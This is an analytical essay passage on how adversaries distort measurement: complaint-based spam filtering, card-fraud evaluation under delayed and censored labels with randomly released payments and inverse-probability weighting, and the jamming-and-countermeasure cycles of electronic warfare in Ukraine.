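A costly signal works best when wanted senders can produce it more easily than spammers can. A low complaint rate is such a signal, because people report unwanted mail more often. Using complaint rates also makes the filter's decisions depend again on what readers want. But the rate is based on a sender's earlier mail, so a new sender doesn't have one.

When a signal costs everyone the same, it can sort people by what they are willing to pay. Suppose a clean address costs every sender 15 a message. A spammer who gains 20 from each delivered message will pay, but a club secretary who values delivery at 10 will not. An operator that filters on clean addresses then delivers the spam and blocks the club's mail.

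Small senders can also exceed the complaint limit more easily. Gmail permanently classes anyone who has once reached the 5,000-message threshold as a bulk sender. A charity that reached it during one appeal and now sends 500 messages a day would have a complaint rate of 0.4 percent after only two complaints in a day. Google would then refuse to help with delivery problems until the rate had stayed below 0.3 percent for seven days in a row. A company that sends a million messages a day could receive 2,000 complaints and still be at 0.2 percent. Gmail also enforces its rules on a faster timetable for new domains, which include any domain that has not sent more than 5,000 messages to Gmail users in a single day since the start of 2024.

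Small senders who use a gmail.com address through an outside mailing service may find their messages blocked, and the City of Montreal advises them to use a domain of their own. In a survey by Mailgun, a company that sells email services, more than a third of senders had not heard of the new rules, and those who sent the most mail were the most likely to know about them. Independent figures on how much wanted mail small senders lose are hard to find.

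### Raising costs and moving spam elsewhere

Supporters of costly signals can reply that perfect filtering is impossible. Gmail's defences stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware in 2023 and blocked nearly 15 billion emails a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Even at that rate, up to 15 million unwanted emails a day could have got through. On this view, the aim should be to make spam unprofitable. In the example, raising the price of a clean address from 15 to 21 would make the spammer give up, although the filter would be no better at recognising spam.

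Profit margins suggest that raising spammers' costs could work. Savage (2013), who worked on *Click Trajectories*, put profit in the business at 16.3 percent of revenue, so even a moderate rise in costs could eliminate it. But spammers may find a way around the new cost. In *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), Virus Bulletin doubted that closing those banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

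McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, were able to test this when brand owners began reporting sellers' bank accounts to the card networks and Visa tightened its rules. They followed 40 sales programmes for two years by buying from them repeatedly. Whenever a merchant account fell out of use, they checked what happened to their next purchase from the same programme:

| Next purchase | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
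|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Went through at a new bank | 69% | 45% |
| None succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints mostly made sellers change banks. Sellers who drew a complaint were only slightly more likely to stop taking payments altogether than those who didn't, and with only 48 accounts the difference could be chance. Changing banks was still expensive, because the old bank could keep money it had held back to cover refunds, in many cases more than $1 million.

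Results differed greatly between trades, which the totals don't show. Complaints about counterfeit software covered all the programmes and every new account they opened. Many of these programmes closed, and one participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for such software). Attempts to continue with PayPal or Bitcoin apparently failed. Two programmes survived by dropping the complaining company's products.

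The campaign against online pharmacies was less thorough, and more of them adapted. In 2010 nearly 90 percent of their card payments carried the correct category code for medicines. By mid-2012 about 70 percent carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. Some pharmacies began demanding identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away customers. One affiliate, an advertiser paid by commission, reported that only about 10 percent of orders were now going through.

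Raising costs worked best when defenders pursued every seller and every replacement account. Unlike email filtering, pressure on payments still affects sellers who move from email to search results or social media. It does little against phishers, who don't need merchant accounts.

It is harder to tell whether better email filters have pushed spammers into text messages and chat apps. Phishers on Facebook spread to more channels when filters caught up with them, but Facebook's engineers could see the move because it happened within one company. A mail provider that counts only its own traffic would record a spammer's departure as a success, even if the same people received the same offer by text. Its records also don't include the spammer's costs, which McCoy and colleagues had to learn about by placing orders and reading criminals' forums.

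## Fraud detection and outcomes that are never observed

Payment companies get better evidence of their misses than mail providers do, because people usually complain when money disappears from their accounts. But the complaint may take weeks, and it comes only if the payment went through.

### From payment to dispute

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how card fraud usually works at Stripe, an online payment processor. Criminals steal card numbers in bulk, for instance by infecting shop tills with malware, and sell them online for $5 to $20 each. A buyer might use one to order a television, then resell the television for perhaps half its value. When the buyer places the order, Stripe uses a model to decide whether to block the payment. The payment gets the label "fraud" only later, if the real cardholder notices the charge on a statement and disputes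 it. If nobody disputes it in time, it counts as legitimate.

The verification delay is the time between a decision and the arrival of the true label. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the operators of one real system blocked only 1 percent of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30 percent within a day, and most of the rest within a week to ten days. Stripe allowed 60 days for disputes, so a model it trained at the end of December used no payments from November or December.

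A censored outcome never arrives at all. If the system blocks a payment, no money moves and the cardholder has nothing to dispute, however long the company waits. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, express both problems in one formula. The label of payment k is available at time t only if

Oₖ(t) = 1[k + Δₖ ≤ t] × Aₖ

equals 1. Here Δₖ is the verification delay, and Aₖ is 1 if anyone ever supplies a label and 0 if not. A delay sets the bracket to 0 for a while, whereas blocking sets Aₖ to 0 permanently. If the delay is unrelated to the decision and the outcome, the labels that have arrived give a fair but outdated picture. Censoring distorts the picture because the system's own decisions determine which labels are missing.

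Investigators supply some labels much sooner, but only for the alerts they have time to check. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) worked with the payment company Worldline and set the limit at 100 alerts a day. About 0.2 percent of transactions were fraudulent, so 100 random checks a day would have found one fraud every five days on average. Investigators therefore mostly checked the riskiest cases. The researchers trained one classifier on this quick feedback and another on older transactions with settled labels, then averaged their scores.

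Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determined which cases would get them. Blocking leaves the riskiest cases unlabeled, while investigation labels those cases and leaves the rest unchecked. Insurers face the problem of unchecked cases, because they can establish fraud only by investigating a claim. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer who always investigated the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. That insurer could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud even as results accumulated. An insurer who picked claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud, did learn it. The simulated pattern never changed, so these results don't show how well random selection would keep up with a live opponent.

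### What an operator can see while waiting

Until the labels arrive, an operator can watch for changes in the payments. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 online transactions by adding artificial changes and hiding the labels for 30 to 180 days. The monitoring detected every change that affected the recorded features. It missed all changes in the fraud that left those features looking the same, which no method can detect without labels. This weakness is realistic because fraudsters try to resemble ordinary customers.

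How serious this problem is depends on which features the operator records. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested detectors on nine weeks of payments from a production system. In the eighth week, a coordinated attack produced 206 small frauds. A conventional classifier missed much of the attack even with periodic retraining, because its latest version predated it. The payments could look normal individually but form an unusual sequence. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history caught 38 percentage points more of these frauds than the classifier did without retraining, though it had seen no labelled examples of the attack.

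### The model that looked worse a year later

Manapat's main example begins on 31 December 2013. Stripe trains a model on payments from January to September and tests it on October's. The results look good, so the company starts blocking every payment with a score above 50 out of 100. A year later it repeats the procedure with the same features, algorithm and amount of data. The test results are much worse, and the new model also does badly in production.

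Manapat says the decline was so large because the first model had been blocking payments for a year, not because fraudsters had adapted, although he agrees that they do adapt. The fraud the first model recognised never went through, so nobody disputed it and it was missing from the new data. Most of the remaining fraud was what the first model had missed. The second model therefore had less fraud to learn from, and its test contained mainly the hard cases. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat adds that a model trained this way is biased towards the residual fraud. If it replaces the old model, it may miss attacks that the old one caught easily. In the Price equation, this damage falls under the transmission term, since no rival version has gained share.

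An operator can separate the two explanations by measuring the old model's catch rate on all fraud, including what it blocks. This rate should fall if fraudsters have learned to evade the model and stay about the same if only the record has changed. Manapat explains how the data could mislead but gives no such figures for the two years, so his talk doesn't establish how much of the decline is due to this.

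### Releasing blocked payments at random

To measure that catch rate, the company has to learn what would have happened to the payments it blocks. The simplest method is to let a few of them through at random. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of 1,000,000 payments score above 50, and the company releases 5 percent of these.

| | Score below 50 | Above 50, released | Above 50, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
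| Payments | 900,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 | unknown |
| Fraud | 10,000 | 4,000 | unknown |

Each released payment represents 20 risky ones, so the 4,000 frauds observed among the released payments represent about 80,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored low, which brings the total to 90,000 and the estimated catch rate to 80,000 out of 90,000, or 0.89. Without weights, the estimate would be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 0.29, because 19 of every 20 risky frauds are missing from the record. The estimated precision is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 0.80.

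The figure of 0.89 would apply if the company blocked everything above 50. Because it releases 5 percent of those cases, it stops about 76,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 0.84.

The released payments also reveal false alarms. The 1,000 legitimate ones represent about 20,000 wrongly flagged payments, or 2.2 percent of all legitimate payments. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the company's real system wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments. A company has to estimate such errors from released payments or assume something about the ones it blocked.

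The general method, inverse-probability weighting, gives each observed payment a weight of one divided by its probability of going through. If pᵢ is that probability and yᵢ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of frauds is

Σ yᵢ/pᵢ, summed over the payments that went through.

A fraud with a release probability of 0.05 has a 1 in 20 chance of entering the record and is weighted by 20 if it does, so on average it counts once. The method fails for any kind of payment that the company never releases, because the record contains no examples to weight. Stripe uses the same weights when it trains new models, to compensate for the fraud that the old model would have removed from the data.

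Releasing the same share at every score is wasteful. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud, so releasing it costs money and teaches the company little. Stripe therefore releases more payments just above the threshold and very few at the top. Manapat shows the calculation with a tiny log of payments that went through:

| Score | Probability of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
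| 10 | 1 | 1 | legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | fraud |
| between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | legitimate |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | fraud |

With a threshold of 50, the blocked payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so the precision is 0.56. All the fraud together has a weight of 6, so the catch rate is 5/6, or 0.83. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase the precision to 1 without changing the catch rate. Lowering it to 40 would give a precision of 0.6 and a catch rate of 1. The company can compare thresholds it has never used and test any number of new models on the same log.

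Like external regret, these comparisons hold the fraudsters' behaviour fixed, so they cannot show which attacks a different threshold would have provoked.

### Deliberate losses and error bars

Every released fraud is a loss that the company could have prevented. Manapat suggests thinking of this as a budget, for example $10,000 a month that the risk team allows for evaluating the model. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, describe a simpler version, a control group in which the company always approves a fixed percentage of transactions. They also point to its high cost. (They worked at Booking.com, the travel site.)

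A larger budget makes the estimate more precise. In the example with a million payments, the estimate of 80,000 risky frauds has a standard error of about 1,200, so the estimated catch rate is accurate to well within one percentage point. A company with a thousandth of the traffic would expect to release only four frauds. If it released two by chance, it would estimate a catch rate of 0.80, and if it released six, 0.92. It could easily mistake that difference for the effect of its latest update.

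Low release rates also produce very large weights. When Stripe first tracked its precision and catch rate over a moving 90-day window, the figures fluctuated. A payment with a score of 100 might have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of release, so if released, it counted as 10,000 payments and shifted the results when it entered or left the window. Adding one legitimate payment of that weight to the example above would lower the estimated precision from 0.80 to 0.73.

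Manapat estimates the error bars by bootstrapping. The analyst draws rows from the log at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates precision and catch rate. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the results vary by chance. The method requires independent rows, but a thief may try a declined card ten more times, and those attempts are not independent. Manapat therefore recommends releasing or blocking whole checkout sessions instead of single payments.

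### If fraudsters notice the releases

A fraudster who tries repeatedly can benefit from random release without knowing about it. At a release rate of 5 percent, even an obvious fraud gets through once in 20 attempts on average. If each attempt uses a new card, the cards for one success would cost $100 to $400 at Manapat's prices. Someone who can resell a stolen television for $500 would still make a profit. Some sellers also refund the price of cards that don't work, which makes failed attempts cheaper.

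Lowering the release rate as the fraud score rises offers some protection. If the company releases only 1 in 10,000 of the most obvious frauds, a fraudster needs $50,000 to $200,000 worth of cards to get one payment through. Close to the threshold, where the release rate in Manapat's example is 0.3, the fraudster needs only about $17 to $67 worth. Keeping the same decision for repeated attempts with one card or device would stop the cheapest retries, but not those with new cards. The company could also release only small payments, but then it would learn nothing about large ones.

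Repeated attempts would distort the estimates as well. The weights would remain correct for the payments that arrived, but more of those payments would be frauds that the model catches easily. Suppose fraudsters added another 80,000 obvious frauds to the million payments. The estimated catch rate would rise from 0.89 to 0.94, although the model would be no better and would miss as many low-scoring frauds as before. An operator can check for this by looking at the number of missed frauds as well as the catch rate.

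Manapat mentions no case of fraudsters exploiting random release, and Tax and colleagues say little is known about how fraudsters respond to detection systems. They do report that fraudsters modify a failed attack until it works and occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them. If one of these retries were released at random, the fraudster might conclude that the old attack worked again. The fraudster would then waste some money on it, but the attack would also return for a reason unrelated to any weakness in the model.

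### Estimating the missing labels

An operator can reduce the noise from large weights by filling in missing labels with estimates. Prati and de Faria count an unlabeled payment as partly fraud and partly legitimate, according to the model's predicted probability of fraud. They first calibrate these probabilities against known outcomes, so that about 30 percent of payments with a probability of 0.3 turn out to be fraud. When a real label arrives, it replaces the estimate.

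The test of the method used 284,807 real card transactions with known labels. The simulation removed the labels from all flagged transactions except a random 10 percent. Estimates from the remaining labels, without weights, understated the catch rate by about 42 percentage points. The correction reduced this bias to 1 point when labels arrived immediately, but only to 14 points when they arrived late. The corrected estimate of F₁, the combined measure of precision and recall, was also about two thirds too low when labels arrived late.

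On a second dataset, of network intrusions, the correction recovered the catch rate almost exactly, but it understated precision by 9 points and specificity (the share of harmless cases the system leaves alone) by 7. In one run that Prati and de Faria examined, the stand-in labels put the share of attacks among the censored cases at 86 percent, when the true figure was 96. The correction therefore made the system look more prone to false alarms than it was. Prati and de Faria did not establish why the correction did badly on late card labels.

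Inverse-probability weighting came within half a percentage point of the true catch rate on both datasets when it used the whole history. It was very noisy when it gave old data rapidly decreasing weight, because the equivalent of fewer than two frauds remained in the card record. It also needs the correct release probabilities. In a separate simulation, the chance of an audit depended on whether a case was fraudulent, and weights that ignored this overstated the catch rate by 23 percentage points. Something similar could happen if employees stopped the releases that looked worst to them without recording it.

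Random release is still necessary with the correction, because without any released cases nobody can check whether the model's probabilities are right for the payments it blocks.

Tan and colleagues, two of whom worked at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, use similar payments as a proxy instead of releasing blocked payments to observe their outcomes. Their language model gives each payment a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks levels 4 and 5. Once a week, a second model studies past errors and proposes rules that would block some payments at level 3 or release some at level 4. A fixed program tests these proposals against outcomes that are at least two weeks old. Outcomes at level 3 are known because those payments went through. Outcomes at level 4 are unknown because those payments were blocked, so the program estimates the fraud there from similar payments at level 3.

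The rules raised precision by 5 percentage points and the catch rate by 7, with almost no increase in the share of payments blocked. Measured by value, the share of fraud caught rose by 19 points. Tan and colleagues think this larger gain may come from the uneven feedback, since missed fraud is direct evidence for stricter rules, while the only evidence for releasing payments is a cautious proxy.

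A new blocking rule also limits the evidence for judging it, because nobody sees the outcomes of the payments it stops. The program therefore retires a rule only if recent data count clearly against it and it fails the original test. This keeps the program from dropping a useful rule because of a few unusual weeks, but a rule could also stay in force after the attack it was written for has ended. The data would show little sign of any legitimate customers it then blocked.

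### Fresh evidence before automating a decision

Even a perfect estimate from random release describes the past, because labels take time to arrive. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that this evidence alone cannot establish a limit on today's risk. Two worlds could have identical records so far, even if every payment the system approves today is legitimate in one and fraudulent in the other. Today's labels have not arrived, so any rule based on the records makes the same decisions in both worlds. The operator can rule out the second world only by assuming something about how fast fraud can change.

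Deng's procedure makes this assumption explicit. Analysts audit a random sample of payments, and the system may approve a group of payments automatically only if

U + L × (average age of the audits) ≤ α.

U is a cautious upper estimate of the fraud rate in the audited sample, L is the largest increase per day the operator is willing to assume, and α is the highest acceptable rate. A similar test applies to automatic blocking. Payments that fail both tests go to an analyst.

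In one example, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days found 85 frauds, a rate of 1.3 percent. The upper estimate was 1.906 percent, just under the 2 percent limit. If the operator assumed no daily increase in the fraud rate (L = 0), the system could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments automatically. The same group would have failed if the operator had assumed an increase of more than about 0.006 percentage points a day.

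Across the whole test on this dataset, the system could automate 84 percent of decisions if the operator assumed no change. Assuming an increase of 0.05 percentage points a day reduced this to 5 percent, and assuming 0.1 points reduced it to zero. But in a separate simulation, ignoring a real increase led the procedure to authorise unsafe automation in up to 99.96 percent of cases.

The audits also take analhysts' time that automation is meant to save. When labels took three days, auditing 5 percent of payments left analysts with 27 percent of all payments to review, including the audits. Auditing 10 percent reduced that share to 23 percent, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. Auditing 30 percent raised it to 38 percent.

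Deng simulated the audits on public datasets whose labels were already known, so the study doesn't show how accurate real analysts would be. The past data were also too sparse to provide a useful value for L, which is a serious gap when the opponent is live, because a criminal group can change its method overnight. When the operator assumed no change, automatic approval was possible in all three main datasets, but automatic blocking was possible in only one. Companies that already block payments automatically may therefore have less evidence for those decisions than they suppose.

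### What random release does not reveal

Random release reveals an outcome only if someone reports it. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), some customers rarely check their card statements. If they never dispute a fraud, the company records it as legitimate, and no weighting can correct this.

The effect on the catch rate depends on which frauds cardholders overlook. If they overlook the same share at every score, the estimated catch rate stays the same. But low-scoring frauds may be harder to notice, since they resemble the cardholder's own purchases. Suppose cardholders dispute all the high-scoring frauds in the example but only half of the low-scoring ones. Then there are 20,000 missed frauds instead of 10,000, and the true catch rate is 0.80 instead of the estimated 0.89. To find the undisputed frauds, the company would have to ask a random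 sample of cardholders about payments they had not disputed.

Labels also depend on what the company counts as fraud. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, Senthil Nathan lists the choice of a label that works for all merchants as one of the main problems Stripe had to solve.

The harm from false alarms is harder still to measure. A customer whose payment fails may buy from another shop and never return. The released payments show how many legitimate customers the system would have blocked, but not how those customers would have reacted, because their payments went through. Tax and colleagues say damage to a company's reputation is also difficult to price.

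Because the releases are random, a company could compare the later purchases of customers whose payments it released with those of similar customers whose payments it blocked. It could then estimate how many customers leave because they were blocked, though the blocked group would include fraudsters, who may come back for other reasons. The comparison would also leave out people who later used a different account and people who never tried to buy because a friend had told them about a blocked payment.

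Other filters may also remove people before they reach the payment page. Tax and colleagues give the example of a shop that updates the fraud detector on its login page. The update changes the mix of people who go on to pay, which changes the payment model's results even if the model and the fraudsters stay the same. The shop cannot learn about the people turned away at login by releasing payments at random. It would also have to let some of those people through at random and accept the extra fraud.

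## Electronic warfare: speed and secrecy

In electronic warfare, each side tries to use radio and similar signals and to stop the other from using them. Soldiers often see within minutes whether a weapon has hit its target, while a payment company may wait two months for a dispute. But the enemy sees the result too, and can start work on a countermeasure the same day. Armies therefore benefit from updating their equipment quickly. They also have a reason to hide their best methods, which then never appear in the enemy's records.

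### How jamming works

A jammer transmits on the same frequencies as a radio signal until the receiver can no longer pick the signal out from background noise. Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable. *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that GPS signals travel about 20,000 kilometres to Earth and are very weak when they arrive, so a jammer on the ground can drown them out with comparatively little power. Spoofing, a related method, feeds the receiver a false signal that makes it miscalculate its position.

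To protect a receiver, engineers can encrypt the genuine signal so that the receiver rejects imitations, but encryption is little help if a powerful jammer stops the receiver from picking up the genuine signal at all. They can also design the receiver to ignore signals from the jammer's direction, or add a second navigation system. The JDAM, an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, has an inertial system that tracks the bomb's motion. According to public figures, a JDAM lands within 5 metres of its target with GPS and within 30 metres without it.

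Jamming can also harm the side that does it. A strong signal gives away the jammer's position, and Ukrainian forces sometimes attack known jammers with drones before firing rockets. The signal can also disrupt friendly radios and navigation. RUSI reports that the Russian army regularly disrupts its own systems this way and often shows little concern. If commanders judge a jammer only by how many enemy weapons miss, they don't measure how many messages their own units fail to receive or any disruption to nearby civilians. General Marc Le Bouil, who is in charge of air defence in France, told parliament that the country's armed forces must study the risk to other equipment before jamming a drone (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 17*, 2025).

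### The Excalibur shell

The Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers towards its target with GPS and an inertial system. *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a 2014 report from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes a trial in the Arizona desert early that year. The Army required 90 percent reliability, and the shells achieved 97 percent. It also required them to land within 10 metres of the target, and half landed within 2 metres. They met the accuracy requirement with or without GPS jamming.

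According to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained, more than half of Ukraine's Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but Russian jamming brought the hit rate below 10 percent over the next several months. Ukraine abandoned the shell that year, and the United States stopped supplying it.

The 97 percent and the less than 10 percent are not directly comparable because the first is reliability, the share of shells that work as designed, and the second is the hit rate, the share that strike their targets. If the shells were as reliable in Ukraine as in Arizona, at least 87 of every 100 worked as designed but missed. A very reliable weapon can therefore miss most of its targets without malfunctioning.

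The accuracy results are easier to compare. The Arizona trial included jamming, but the Army ran it to a plan approved in advance, so the jamming was an oblivious opponent that could not adapt to the shell over months as the Russians did. The fall in the hit rate is the best evidence of adaptation, because the earlier and later rates use the same measure and come from the same war.

The size of that fall is uncertain because, according to the Ukrainian assessment, gunners fired far fewer shells later in the period and nobody observed where many of them landed. Jamming may not explain all of the fall, since some other guided shells that don't rely on GPS also became less effective, and nobody knew why. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the US Congress of a decline from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks, as Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system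 is only about 2 weeks* (2024) reports, but the Ukrainian figures suggest a slower one.

### Where the six-week figure comes from

Armies in Ukraine need an average of six weeks to develop a countermeasure to a new technology, according to The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (October 2026). The figure comes from a French parliamentary committee report, Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc's *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), which credits the French armed forces staff and gives no method. The report's summary describes the six weeks as the time to a countermeasure, but the main text describes it as the time until an innovation either spreads or meets a countermeasure.

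Le Bouil had given parliament the same figure in November 2025, also without explaining how it was derived. Since he is a senior French officer, the two statements may well have the same origin. The figure is probably an informed estimate, so relying on it to the week would be unwise.

Other estimates range from two weeks to six months, partly because they measure different things. Patt told Congress that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks. Janis Kazocins, a former security adviser to Latvia's president, told The Canadian Press that what works today may fail in six or eight weeks. Theatrum Belli's *Drones, épine dorsale des guerres contemporaines* cites a European Parliament report that puts Ukraine's innovation cycles at three to six months. Developing a new drone can take longer than countering an existing one.

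Some countermeasures need almost no development. Kazocins recalled that Ukrainian forces had built an effective system that detected Russian drones by sound and shot them down with heavy machine guns. The Russians then flew the drones 400 metres higher, out of the guns' range.

Other weapons keep working for longer. Nearly 90 percent of the American GBU-39 bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, according to assessments completed by April 2024, about five months after the first delivery. That success did not extend to a ground-launched version of the bomb, which proved ineffective.

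### A model of speed and durability

A simple model shows what a countermeasure time of six weeks means for the side that has to respond. Suppose a fix takes D weeks to field and then works for L weeks before the enemy defeats it. If work on the next fix starts when the current one fails, each cycle lasts D + L weeks, and the army has a working fix for L of them. The share of time covered is

coverage = L / (D + L).

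The table uses L = 6. The last column shows how long a slower fix would have to keep working to match the coverage of a fix that takes one week.

| Weeks to field a fix (D) | Share of time covered | Weeks per year without a working fix | Working life needed to match D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 7 | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 67% | 17 | 18 weeks |
| 6 | 50% | 26 | 36 weeks |

An army that takes six weeks to respond with a fix would need that fix to last more than eight months to keep up with an army that takes a week. Reducing the delay is usually easier than making fixes last longer, because the army controls much of the delay, while the enemy largely decides how long a fix lasts.

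Fielding a fix a week sooner also raises coverage more than making it last a week longer, as long as D is shorter than L. With D = 3 and L = 6, fielding it sooner raises coverage from 67 to 75 percent, while making it last longer raises coverage only to 70 percent. If D were longer than L, the extra week of life would help more, so the advantage of speed is greatest for armies that are already fast.

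Speed can make up for poor quality. Suppose a fix rushed out in one week works in only 60 percent of the situations in which soldiers need it. It still protects them 51 percent of the time overall, slightly more than a fix that takes six weeks to produce and always works. An army that measures only protection will therefore prefer the rushed fix, whatever happens in the other 40 percent of situations.

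The model treats every fix as either working or useless, which can be too simple, as the JDAM shows. Ukraine began using the bombs in February 2023, and within weeks Russian jamming reduced their hit rate. The manufacturers delivered a more resistant guidance system in May, but Russian forces increased their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The fix took roughly two months and lost much of its effect in about another two, so under the model, coverage would be around 50 percent. Yet more than 60 percent of the bombs hit their targets for much of the year, because jamming made them less effective but not useless.

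The model also holds L fixed when D changes, much as external regret holds the opponent's moves fixed. An enemy that meets new fixes every few weeks may get better at defeating them. If cutting D from three weeks to one led the enemy to respond in two weeks instead of six, coverage would be 67 percent again, and the army would field three times as many fixes for the same protection.

### How fast an update can be

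Some updates now take hours. Colonel Josh Koslov, commander of the unit that maintains the software and data for the US Air Force's electronic-warfare equipment, had set a goal of updating a system within three hours instead of days. By June 2024, more than half of the 70 systems the unit worked on met that goal, Losey (2024) reported in *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*.

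If three hours were the whole delay, coverage with L = 6 would be 99.7 percent. But someone must first notice the enemy's new signal, record it and check that it is real, and then the update must reach the units that need it. Suppose these steps take seven days and the update takes another three. Cutting the update to three hours would raise coverage only from 81 to 85 percent. Koslov said that his unit needed more resources to process data at wartime scale and to send the results back to the field.

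American forces usually consider a change of tactics first, such as avoiding the threat, because software takes longer to change and hardware longer still. They may use new tactics as a stopgap while engineers prepare a lasting fix. A US official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon has sometimes given Ukraine solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. Ukrainian officials complained that the process was slow and bureaucratic.

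### What speed favours and what it squeezes out

When speed matters this much, armies will tend to keep equipment that soldiers can change quickly. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, interviewed a trainer from Typhoon, a Ukrainian drone unit. Many of the pilots and engineers he described combine the same Chinese parts in different ways. Pilots have to understand their drones well enough to repair them in the field, and modular parts let them replace one component without waiting for a new drone. Colonel David Brassard, who commands NATO's brigade in Latvia, told The Canadian Press that Ukrainian soldiers also modify drones at the front with 3D printers and their own software.

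Rapid adaptation also favours cheap, replaceable drones. Le Gleut and colleagues report that Ukraine uses up to 15,000 drones a day and made about 4.5 million in 2025. A drone that will probably fly only once has little need for protection against jammers of the distant future. The speed of change is also why Kazocins warned NATO countries against stockpiling today's best Ukrainian drones and said they should buy a service that keeps developing.

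Testing is harder to fit into such a schedule. The Excalibur's operational test began in January 2014, and the Army approved full production on 25 June, almost six months or about four six-week cycles later. The test office also recommended further work on how terrain, vegetation and body armour changed the shell's effects. A unit under fire is unlikely to delay a fix to study such questions, even though the answers might matter later.

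Documentation may suffer too, although soldiers do keep records that help with the next fix. When Typhoon's pilots lose control of a drone, analysts record its route, altitude and the frequencies in use, and look for patterns over longer periods. Soldiers have less reason to record why they chose a part or which conditions they never tried. Training material also goes out of date quickly. A new pilot needs at least three months to reach beginner level, and the enemy could defeat two successive fixes in that time.

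Fast updating also leaves little evidence about rare conditions. If a fault appears only on the coldest day of the year, a fix used for six weeks has about a one in nine chance of being in use that day, so most fixes are replaced without anyone finding the fault. The army still faces the coldest day every year, with whatever fix it is using at the time.

Soldiers' own choices can also remove evidence. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that people fighting for their lives will try a new weapon three times and then throw it aside. A weapon that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three tries, so soldiers who follow this rule will sometimes discard useful equipment. The rule is still sensible for soldiers who might not survive a fourth failure. But once they stop using a weapon, its outcome is censored like that of a blocked payment, because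 nobody learns whether the jamming has ended or a later patch would have worked.

The hit rate also doesn't measure how far a weapon lands from its target. When Russian jamming first affected the JDAM, in the weeks after its introduction, bombs missed by anywhere from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. A bomb that lands a kilometre away is more likely to hit bystanders, but the hit rate counts every miss the same. An army that judges fixes by hit rate alone couldn't tell whether a fix made the misses smaller or larger.

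One fair argument for fast updating is that soldiers also die during slow, careful development, because they have no protection while they wait. A team away from the front can do some of the missing work by testing each fix after soldiers have started using it. This doesn't delay the fix, but the enemy may defeat it before the results arrive. The results would then be useful mainly for parts that engineers reuse in the next fix.

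### Leaving the radio behind

Sometimes an army can stop competing over radio signals altogether. In response to jamming, drone makers developed models that a pilot controls through an optical fibre several kilometres long. The fibre carries the commands and the video, so radio jamming has no effect. This is a larger change than switching to another frequency, which the enemy can usually follow.

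A drone controlled by fibre-optic cable has to carry the fibre, which adds weight, limits its range and can snag or break. Armies accept these drawbacks to make the enemy's jammers useless. Another way to avoid relying on a radio link is to let the drone steer itself. Le Gleut and colleagues say that near-total jamming at the front is pushing armies towards greater autonomy, which raises questions about human control that can't be answered from a hit rate.

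An army can also use unguided weapons, which have no navigation signal to jam. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked its supporters for unguided M26 rockets. These scatter many small bombs over a wide area, so they can hit a target even when the rocket is inaccurate. The wide scatter also endangers more bystanders, and bombs that fail to explode can kill people long afterwards. A record of successful strikes would leave out most of this harm.

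After one side leaves a channel, the enemy can still attack the drone itself, and each new form of attack brings a response. Le Bouil gives the example of Russia's Shahed attack drones, which gained rear-facing cameras after Ukraine developed drones to intercept them.

Resistance to jamming may meanwhile decline through disengagement, because drones controlled by fibre-optic cable do equally well against jammers with or without anti-jamming protection. Designers may remove that protection to save weight and see no effect on results. They would discover the loss only if something forced them back to radio.

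### Keeping a method in reserve

Every use of a weapon also gives the enemy a training signal. The enemy can record the weapon's transmissions, examine the wreckage and see which countermeasures worked. An army may therefore hold back its best methods until it badly needs them.

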